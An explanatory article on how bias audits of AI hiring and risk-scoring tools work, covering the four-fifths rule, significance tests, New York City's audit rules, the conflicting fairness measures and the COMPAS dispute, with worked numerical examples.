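# Bias audits of AI systems and the representativeness of training data: what they can establish and what the law requires

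## What is a bias audit, and what is it meant to find?

A bias audit assesses whether an automated system treats or affects groups of people differently. These are usually protected groups, meaning people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race or sex. The systems audited are those that score, rank or select people, such as software that sorts job applications or estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan. Developers audit their own products, and regulators, researchers and journalists audit other people's. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to have it audited for bias.

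This field has no single accepted definition of an audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe AI auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, its development and its behaviour against criteria the auditor sets beforehand. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, include independence in their definition, although they also discuss audits by a company's own staff. Birhane and colleagues, whose definition appears in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), require both independence and the aim of accountability. In practice, the word covers anything from a one-page table of pass rates to an inspection lasting months.

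### How a system learns to select people

A résumé screener will be the running example. Employers use such tools mostly where applications far outnumber jobs. In 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published *Key findings* on automated recruitment, which includes the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles.

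To build a screener, a developer collects past résumés and gives each a label, which is a recorded outcome such as "hired" or "received a good performance review". The developer also turns each résumé into features, such as years of experience, type of degree, and the words the applicant used. A learning program then adjusts the weight of each feature until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The resulting rule comes from these examples, not from anyone's written description of a good applicant. The program uses the rule to give each new applicant a score, often between 0 and 1. The employer or the vendor sets a cut-off, and applicants above it go on to a recruiter.

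Screeners in real use follow this pattern with variations. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the models of the vendor pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. For each client, the company trained a model to tell the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database, so the label was roughly "resembles the people who already work here". The usual cut-off was 0.5, and on average the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. With about 2,400 applications per position, employers typically rejected the rest without a person considering them.

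An employer can also skip the training step and instruct a general-purpose language model to answer yes or no for each résumé. Such a model has not been trained on the employer's own records, but the same concerns arise because it has learned from very large amounts of text that people wrote, and from any further training its developer gave it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has two theories of discrimination, and much of the vocabulary of bias audits comes from them. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines disparate treatment as intentional harm on the basis of race, sex or another forbidden ground. Disparate impact is disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a policy that looks neutral, whatever the intent. An employer that sets its screener to mark down women commits disparate treatment. If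 the screener marks down applicants with gaps in employment, and more women than men have such gaps, the issue is disparate impact.

The same document gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. The rule excludes far more women than men. The employer may answer that workers need to reach the shelves. Even if that is true, the applicants can win by showing that step stools would solve the problem. Step stools would then be a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. A legal claim therefore begins with a statistical gap, but the gap does not establish liability by itself. This account is now disputed within the US government. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the theory reaches only practices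 that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

The two theories fit software awkwardly because a program can learn to penalise a group without anyone at the company asking for that or knowing about it.

### Where bias can enter

If the training data includes few older applicants, the program has few examples to learn what predicts their success, and its errors may be concentrated among them. An overall accuracy figure can hide this. For example, a program that misjudges 50 of 1,000 applicants has an error rate of 5%. But if 50 of the 1,000 are over sixty and the program misjudges 20 of them, its error rate for that group is 40%.

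Bias in the labels can be harder to fix. "Hired" records what recruiters decided, not who would have done the job well, and a performance review reflects the prejudices of the manager who wrote it. A program that fits such labels closely will reproduce any bias they contain. The best-known case is an internal recruiting tool at Amazon. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), Dastin reported in 2018 that the tool had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". Training it on more records of the same kind would not have fixed this.

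Developers sometimes remove race and sex from the features, but this has a limited effect because other features carry the same information. For instance, the age at which a person began programming correlates with sex. It may also help predict the person's skill, in which case removing it would make the model less accurate. The pymetrics games contained no overt demographic information, and the company tried to remove bias from each model during development, yet Bommasani and colleagues still found racial disparities in the recommendations.

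Testing the screener at one cut-off does not establish how it treats men and women at another, even if the scores stay the same. If 100 men and 100 women are scored, 60 men and 54 women might pass at a cut-off of 0.5, so women would pass nine-tenths as often as men. At 0.8, 20 men and 12 women might pass, so women would pass only six-tenths as often.

Finally, people act on the output. A recruiter may treat a score as one piece of advice or may never open the low-scoring applications. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* found that some employers may wrongly believe their tools only support decisions when the tools in fact make them, and that this problem was most visible in rejections. The report notes that its findings came from voluntary engagement with employers, not from an audit or investigation. Rejection also affects future data. A person whom the screener wrongly rejects never builds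 up a work record at the company, so the data used to retrain the system doesn't show that the rejection was a mistake.

### Four kinds of audit

The most common kind of bias audit examines the decisions a system has made in real use. The auditor sorts these decisions by group and compares selection rates, the share of each group's applicants whom the system advances. Bommasani and colleagues did this on an unusually large scale, with about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Among the positions with enough data to test, 10.62% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning that the models selected them at a substantially lower rate than the most selected group. The researchers tested for this using the American four-fifths rule together with a test of statistical significance. This method has the advantage of measuring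 real decisions about real people, but it does not show what caused a gap.

A paired test compares the outputs for two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In the classic 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

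Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this design to fourteen language models. They took about 6,000 real job postings and built 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender. Only the names differed: one was distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model received the instruction to act as a hiring manager and reply "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. Most pairs got the same answer twice and say nothing about bias. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 1,396 pairs got different answers, and in 953 of them the "yes" went to the White name, against 443 for the Black name. The gap is the difference between the two counts over the number of pairs:

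(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should split about 698 each way. The actual split was too lopsided to be plausibly due to chance. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though the evidence for two of them was weak after correcting for the number of models tested.

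Results like these may not carry over to a different test set-up. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who varied only names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and whether they asked the model to rate or rank applicants affected the results about as much as the names did. A paired test on names would also miss bias triggered by other cues. The same paper cites work in which models made racist decisions from dialect alone.

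In a review of the training data, the auditor checks who is in the records the system learned from, where the records came from and how they were labelled. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes a company that had built a large database of candidates from job-networking sites and data vendors. The company had divided the profiles at random into sets for training and testing its search tool, without checking that either set was representative, and it was unclear how it kept the sets apart. Keeping them apart is important because a developer who tests a system on the examples it learned from may never notice its errors. The auditor cannot predict the finished system's behaviour from the training data alone. Cen and Alur point out that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the learning method and its settings, and that these may differ in fairness as well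 as accuracy.

The last kind is a review of the organisation's procedures. The ICO's 2024 report is mainly an audit of this type. Between August 2023 and May 2024, its auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed technical and compliance staff at companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools. They issued 296 recommendations, which covered data protection generally and not only bias. A table of selection rates would not show some of the problems they found. Several providers guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and generally could not show that the guesses were accurate enough for monitoring bias. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. One provider had launched its product with no planned accuracy test, relying on the tool being "at least better than random".

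### Who carries out an audit

Cen and Alur divide auditors into internal auditors, who work for the organisation under audit; external auditors, whom the organisation hires; and third parties, whom it does not hire. Third parties include regulators, journalists, academics and non-profit organisations.

Most testing by developers is internal. The developer holds the data and can fix a problem before launch, but outsiders trust internal audits less. Verma and colleagues attribute this partly to organisations doing these audits in different ways and partly to how rarely they share the results. Outside audits can also fall short. The company with the candidate database had paid for an outside test of adverse impact, but that test used only artificial data. New York City's law requires an independent auditor, yet *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* notes research suggesting that audits under the law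 can meet the legal requirement while remaining incomplete assessments of bias.

Third parties have to arrange their own access to evidence. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. According to *Access Denied* (2025), ProPublica's journalists used individual records obtained through a public records request. Bommasani and colleagues got their data directly from pymetrics, under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto the research.

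### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that an audit "found bias" can mean that certain records showed a disparity, that the system treats similar cases differently, or that the system is unfair or unlawful. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Outcome statistics bear directly on the claim about records. The pymetrics figures show that particular models recommended Black applicants for particular positions at lower rates over four years, but not that the models treated equally qualified people differently. Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a system's output may correlate with a protected trait only because the trait correlates with something relevant to the task, such as education. Ferrara also describes how a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel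 and the selection rates are equal, which makes equal rates poor evidence of equal treatment.

A paired test is the natural evidence for the claim that like cases get different treatment, though it covers only the cues and instructions that the auditor tried. A system can pass such a test and still produce a disparity. The six-foot rule in the stockroom would pass any paired test on sex, because it treats a man and a woman of the same height identically, but it would still exclude most women.

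A review of the training data is separate from both. It can reveal a disparity in the records, for example that recruiters hired women at a lower rate in the past, but this is a fact about the recruiters. The disparity gives a reason to suspect a problem in the system, or helps explain one that another test has found.

Measurements alone cannot establish whether a system is unfair or unlawful, because that also depends on the standard applied. Gao and colleagues hold that favouring either group violates the basic requirement of equal treatment, but a reader who cares more about final outcomes might judge a small preference differently from the same numbers. A disparate-impact case depends on whether the practice caused the gap, whether the employer can justify it and whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. Outcome statistics help answer the first question. To answer the other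 two, or to determine intent in a disparate-treatment case, a court needs to know why the company chose the features and the cut-off, and what else it considered. A review of procedures can find this evidence in design documents and interviews. Cen and Alur regard testing the system from outside as the minimum for a meaningful audit, but acknowledge that it cannot provide such evidence.

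## How is a disparity between groups calculated?

Suppose 600 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the résumé screener advances 300 of the men and 38 of the women. The selection rate is 50% for men (300/600) and 38% for women (38/100). The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get that group's impact ratio. The ratio is 1 for men, who have the highest rate, and 0.38/0.50 = 0.76 for women. The women's ratio is below 0.8, which is evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule.

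The same steps work for any number of groups. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, adopted the rule jointly with other agencies. The questions and answers in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines* give the example of an employer that hires 60% of White applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by the White rate gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the American Indian ratio indicates adverse impact, because the ratio must be below 0.80.

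The impact ratio also depends on who counts as an applicant. Under the EEOC's answers, a person who voluntarily withdraws no longer does. If 15 of the 62 unsuccessful women had withdrawn, the rate for women would be 38/85, or 45%, and their impact ratio would rise to 0.89.

The agencies described the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for directing their attention to serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC is close to rescinding the guidelines that contain the rule.

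### Could chance explain the gap?

A screener that took no account of sex, directly or indirectly, would still rarely advance exactly the same share of men and women, because the applicants for any one job are a limited sample. Auditors therefore test whether chance could plausibly have produced the gap. Bommasani and colleagues used a common method, the two-sample pooled z-test. It needs four numbers:

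- n₁ and s₁, the number of applicants and the selection rate in the group with the highest rate
- n₂ and s₂, the same figures for the group of interest

The auditor first calculates p, the selection rate for both groups together:

p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The test statistic is then:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The top of the fraction is the observed gap. The bottom is the standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance would typically produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. A z of 2 means the observed gap is twice this typical size. By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. If there were no underlying difference, chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 5% of the time.

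For the 600 men and 100 women, p is 338/700, or 0.483. The standard error is 0.054 and the gap is 0.12, so z is about 2.2. The table compares this result with those of two other employers.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 600 (50%) | 38 of 100 (38%) | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| 300 of 600 (50%) | 19 of 50 (38%) | 0.76 | 1.6 |
| 30,000 of 60,000 (50%) | 4,750 of 10,000 (47.5%) | 0.95 | 4.6 |

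Where 100 women applied, the gap is large by the four-fifths rule and unlikely to be due to chance. Like other outcome statistics, these results alone do not show unequal treatment.

Where only 50 women applied, the gap is just as large, but the auditor can't rule out chance. This doesn't show that the screener treats men and women alike, because a test with so few women could easily miss a real difference. If the underlying rates were 50% and 38%, samples of 600 men and 50 women would give a significant result only about 37% of the time. In its answers, the EEOC gives this weakness of small samples as the reason for relying mainly on the four-fifths rule instead of a significance test. It is better to get more data, which the 1978 guidelines allow, suggesting a longer period or results from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere.

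When the numbers are small enough, the ratio means little. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a White one, the selection rate would have been 20% for Black applicants and 18.75% for White applicants. The agencies would not presume adverse impact from these figures alone, but they would if the lower rate persisted over time.

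Used alone, the four-fifths rule thus produces errors in both directions. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, published in *Management Science*, concludes that the rule will miss many actual cases of discrimination and make a substantial fraction of fair practices appear discriminatory.

### Is the gap large enough to matter?

With 70,000 applicants, the problem is reversed. Women passed 95% as often as men, yet z is 4.6, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about four times in a million. Given enough applicants, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so z does not measure how large or important a gap is. Judging a gap's importance, or practical significance, requires judgment. If women had passed at the men's rate, 250 more of them would have advanced. Some people would consider that a serious loss, and others a minor difference between two very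 similar rates.

Under the 1978 guidelines, a gap that passes the four-fifths rule may still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". In a hypothetical example from the EEOC, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic White people nationwide. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, well above 0.8. But Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies would consider this adverse impact.

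The ratio of 0.95 in the table is close to this 0.94, but the rejection rates there are 52.5% and 50%, so women are only 1.05 times as likely to be rejected. When nearly everyone passes, the impact ratio stays close to 1 even if one group receives most of the rejections. Readers can judge a disparity much better when an auditor reports both rates and the number of people affected than when they see only the ratio.

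Which of the three employers counts as having a disparity also depends on the standard used. The four-fifths rule alone would identify the two with a ratio of 0.76, while a significance test alone would identify the ones with 100 and 10,000 female applicants. Bommasani and colleagues required a disparity to meet both standards, and only the one at the employer with 100 female applicants does.

New York City requires auditors to calculate impact ratios but does not require a z-test. Its rules let an employer use test data if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit. In its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says it has set no specific requirement for statistical significance and leaves that decision to the auditor.

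### Tools that give scores

Many tools score applicants and leave the decision to the employer, so there may be no selections to count. For these tools, New York City uses the scoring rate, which the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) defines as the rate at which people in a category score above the median for the whole sample. The auditor divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. For example, if 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

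An auditor can use this method without knowing where an employer will set its cut-off, but doing so amounts to assuming that the employer advances half of all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that a comparison at this one point can't reliably detect bias, because two groups can pass the median at the same rate and still have very different scores above it.

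One of their theoretical examples can be applied to hiring. A screener gives 100 men and 100 women scores from 0 to 100, and the median is 50. Half of the men and half of the women score above the median, so both scoring rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.00. But the high-scoring men cluster around 80 and the high-scoring women around 70, both with a standard deviation of 5. The employer interviews only applicants who score above 75, which is one standard deviation below the centre of the men's cluster and one above the centre of the women's. About 84% of the 50 high-scoring men therefore get an interview, compared with about 16% of the 50 high-scoring women.

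| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (the median) | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| 75 (used by the employer) | 42 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 0.19 |

An audit that followed the median method would report perfect parity for a tool that keeps nearly all women out of the interviews.

Real differences are usually less extreme. Filippi and colleagues analysed data from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used a cut-off of 50. The data included the sex and ethnicity of 77,460 candidates. The researchers checked each model for both traits, and in four of these 20 comparisons, some group's ratio was below 0.8 at the median but not at the real cut-off, or the reverse. In three of the four, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the cut-off. With one model, for instance, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of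 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. In the fourth, Asian candidates had a ratio just under 0.80 at the median but 0.91 at the cut-off. The two methods agreed in the other 16 comparisons, but the researchers had expected little difference because the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale.

An earlier draft of the city's rules compared the groups' average scores instead, which would have been worse because it understated the disparity in all four cases. Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut-off and then reporting either the average ratio or the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the candidates of two or more races, the average was 0.83 and the share was 0.65. These summaries use much more of the data, but unless the auditor adjusts the weights, they give equal weight to cut-offs that no employer would choose.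 An employer with 10,000 applications for 100 places needs to know the impact ratio at high cut-offs. If the real cut-off is known, the researchers advise analysing the results as passes and failures at that point instead. New York City's requirements are a minimum, so an auditor can add this calculation.

### Combinations of traits and very small groups

A tool may appear fair by sex and fair by race and still disadvantage people with a particular combination of the two. For example, a screener might receive 100 applicants from each of four groups and advance 60 White men, 40 White women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, White applicants and Black applicants alike, so the impact ratios by sex and by race are all 1.00. But White women and Black men advance only two-thirds as often as White men and Black women, a statistically significant gap (z =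 2.8).

Auditors call combinations of sex and race or ethnicity intersectional groups. The EEOC's answers do not require comparing these groups, on the reasoning that a neutral and objective procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup. New York City requires the comparison, and its rules combine two sexes with seven categories of race and ethnicity to form 14 groups.

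Dividing the applicants this finely leaves some groups so small that one person's result can change the impact ratio considerably. In one worked example in *The Rules of the City of New York*, with more than 2,500 applicants, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, and z is only 0.9. In another example, with 168 applicants, two of the groups contain four people each. Two of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.67. If a third had, the ratio would have been 1.00.

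The city lets auditors omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they justify this and still report the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. But the ratio's reliability depends on the number of people in the group, not its share of the data. A group of four in a dataset of 168 makes up 2.4%, so the auditor must calculate a ratio for it. In a dataset of 70,000, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,000, which is more than enough people for a significance test.

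In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) recommend abolishing the 2% exclusion because the groups it leaves out may be especially vulnerable to bias. Their company, Eticas.ai, sells audits under New York City's law. Of the 16 combinations of sex and race they list from the city's census data, eight are below 2% of the population, including Native American women at 0.11%. Abolishing the exclusion would make these groups less likely to be omitted, but a ratio based on a handful of people would still be unreliable. Pooling several years of data for the same job would help more.

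### False alarms from many tests

Comparing many groups can also produce a large disparity by chance, even when the screener treats all of them alike. If 14 groups of 50 people each had the same underlying selection rate of 50%, the highest observed rate would typically be around 62% and the lowest around 38%. The lowest group's impact ratio would then be about 0.61.

Significance tests reduce this problem but do not remove it. In 100 comparisons with no real difference, about five will reach a z of 1.96 by chance. An auditor who tests hundreds of jobs and reports only the significant results can therefore make a fair system look biased.

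The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more tests. The auditor converts each z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no underlying difference. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, counts a gap as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of tests. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but it misses many real differences. Bommasani and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to at most 5%, on average, of the results reported as significant.

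Suppose an auditor tests five jobs and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.041, 0.045 and 0.30. Without a correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. To apply Benjamini–Hochberg, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. The limits here are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its limit, and treats it and all smaller ones as significant. Here that p-value is 0.018, so two results remain significant. The Bonferroni limit would be 0.01 for every job, leaving only one.

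In the pymetrics results, the correction reduced the share of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6% of the 772 tested. For Hispanic applicants, the share fell from 6.1% to 0.8% of 748 positions. The positions no longer flagged may still be unfair, because a stricter test also misses some real disparities, especially where there are few applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected figures may be equally relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC may choose to investigate particular employers. With the correction, whether a job counts as showing adverse impact can depend on how many other jobs the auditor tested and on their results. The p-value of 0.041 above would have been significant if the auditor had tested that job alone.

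## Why can a system not satisfy every measure of fairness at once?

The impact ratio compares how often a system selects people from each group, but it does not measure whether the system selects the right people. Other fairness measures compare the system's decisions with the actual outcomes. These measures conflict when groups differ in their base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome being predicted. For the résumé screener, the base rate is the share of a group's applicants who would do the job well.

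### Four measures and the complaints behind them

In the formulas below, Y is 1 for a suitable applicant and 0 for an unsuitable one. Ŷ is 1 if the screener selects the applicant, S is the applicant's score and A is the applicant's group. The vertical bar means "among", so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share selected among members of group a.

Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, requires this quantity to be the same for every group:

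P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

It answers the complaint that one group gets fewer of the interviews.

Equalised odds requires two quantities to be the same for every group:

True positive rate (TPR) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

False positive rate (FPR) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

The true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants the screener selects, and the suitable applicants it rejects are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants it selects. When these rates differ by sex, the complaint is that suitable women are less likely to get an interview than suitable men, or that unsuitable men are more likely to get one than unsuitable women.

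Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, concerns the people selected:

Positive predictive value (PPV) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a)

If 70% of the selected men turn out to be suitable but only 50% of the selected women do, selection is weaker evidence of suitability for a woman than for a man, and interviewers may learn to give women's selection less weight.

Calibration applies the same idea to every score s:

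P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

Calibration requires, for example, that 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 in each group be suitable. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that without calibration, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

### How unequal base rates cause the conflict

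*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a short identity to show why these measures conflict. Suppose a group has n applicants and a base rate of p.

- The group has p × n suitable applicants, and the screener selects TPR × p × n of them.
- These make up a share PPV of everyone selected, so the total selected is TPR × p × n / PPV.
- The remaining people selected are unsuitable, and they number TPR × p × n × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

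Dividing this last number by the number of unsuitable applicants, (1 − p) × n, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same predictive value and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. This is true of human recruiters as well as software. The table shows two groups of 1,000 applicants, with a predictive value and a true positive rate of 70% in both.

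| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Suitable and selected | 350 | 210 |
| Unsuitable and selected | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

The impact ratio for group B is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, well below the four-fifths threshold. Unsuitable applicants are also more than twice as likely to get an interview if they belong to group A.

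Each way of correcting this creates another disparity. If the employer selects 500 people from group B to equalise the selection rates, at most 300 of them can be suitable, so the predictive value for that group is at most 60%. If the employer instead selects only 300 people from group A, with a predictive value of 70%, 210 of them are suitable, so the screener finds 42% of group A's suitable applicants, compared with 70% of group B's. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that selection rates and predictive values can both be equal despite different base rates, but that one group's true positive rate may then be very low. To equalise the false positive rates at 30%, the employer would have to interview 120 more unsuitable people from group B, which would lower that group's predictive value to 50%.

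*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same base rates to test a simulated risk score that is calibrated in both groups. With one cut-off for everyone, the predictive values were close, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the false positive rates were 26.7% and 9.3%. Separate cut-offs could equalise the error rates, but the second group's predictive value then fell to 53.9% and overall accuracy fell from 75.1% to 72.9%.

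### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score of suitable applicants is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of unsuitable applicants. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

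The reason is fairly simple. Let m₁ be the average score of suitable applicants and m₀ that of unsuitable applicants, each the same in both groups. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so for each group:

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives:

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) × (m₁ − m₀)

If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must equal 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every suitable applicant must then score 1 and every unsuitable applicant 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, both sides of the equation are zero and the conditions do not conflict. Some score can then meet them all, although a particular screener may not.

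Dropping one condition helps only to a limited extent. According to *On Fairness and Calibration*, a calibrated score can have either equal false negative rates or equal false positive rates across groups, but not both. Even with only one of these rates equal, the result is no better than taking an existing system and randomising some of its predictions.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ between two groups, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three requirements: equal selection rates at every cut-off, equal error rates at every cut-off, and the same meaning for each score in both groups. It also notes that researchers studying school and job tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already found that their competing definitions of fairness were incompatible.

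### The dispute over COMPAS

The modern debate began with ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS, a tool courts use to predict reoffending. A "positive" in COMPAS is a prediction of high risk, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas in hiring a false positive benefits the applicant.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared defendants' scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. The journalists counted a new arrest as reoffending and treated both medium and high scores as a prediction of higher risk.

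| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that the label had about the same predictive value for both groups, as the last row shows. The company's earlier study had also found similar accuracy by race. In pairs where only one defendant reoffended, the reoffender had the higher score 69% of the time among white defendants and 67% among Black defendants. Other researchers found that the scores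 were calibrated.

Both sides' figures could be correct, and Chouldechova's identity shows why. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and true positive rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in base rates. The gap still harms the people wrongly labelled. It also did not result from ProPublica's cut-off, which critics considered too low. When the journalists counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely labelled.

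### Accepting small differences

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the impossibility theorem matters less in practice because few people need the measures to be exactly equal across groups. They calculated which combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value are possible if each may differ by up to five percentage points between groups. Many combinations were possible when base rates differed by less than 20 points, and more accurate systems allowed more of them.

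If the screener in the hiring example were more accurate, with the predictive value rising from 70% to 90% in both groups and the true positive rate staying at 70%, the false positive rates would be 7.8% and 3.3%, a difference of 4.4 points. The impact ratio would still be 0.6, because the ratio of the selection rates equals the ratio of the base rates whenever both groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate, however accurate the screener is.

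Bell and colleagues also tested their claim on five real datasets. For commuting time in New York, where base rates differed by up to 20.6 points between racial groups, they found selections that met their limits as long as the system selected between 5% and 55% of people. For results in a German exam in Ukraine, with a gap of 18.4 points between rural and urban students, they found none. They searched for these selections using the recorded outcomes, which an employer does not have when choosing whom to interview. The experiments therefore show that a fair selection can exist, but not that a developer could train a system to find it. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that even approximately satisfying their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two papers differ mainly over how much difference is tolerable.

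Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much unfairness has to remain. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated overall, they prove that:

miscalibration + error imbalance = mean squared error × (group A's share of positives − group A's share of negatives)

The terms on the left are weighted sums of the differences between groups. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the "total unfairness budget". In the hiring example, 70% of selected applicants and 20% of rejected ones are suitable, and using these rates as predictions gives a mean squared error of 0.18. Group A makes up 62.5% of suitable applicants and 41.7% of unsuitable ones, so the budget is 0.18 × (0.625 − 0.417), or 0.0375. A screener with half the squared error would have half the budget.

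The identity implies that a developer who adjusts a system without making it more accurate can only trade one kind of unfairness for another. In experiments on the COMPAS data, standard methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another, and they also increased the total. A small total does not prove that a system is fair, because differences that favour opposite groups can cancel out.

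### Choosing by the cost of each error

Another response is to decide which mistakes matter most. In hiring, much of the harm from wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant falls on the applicant, so an auditor concerned with applicants might compare true positive rates. An employer worried about wasted interviews would look at predictive value. Which mistakes matter most also depends on what the decision leads to. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores direct people to support, in which case a high score may be a benefit.

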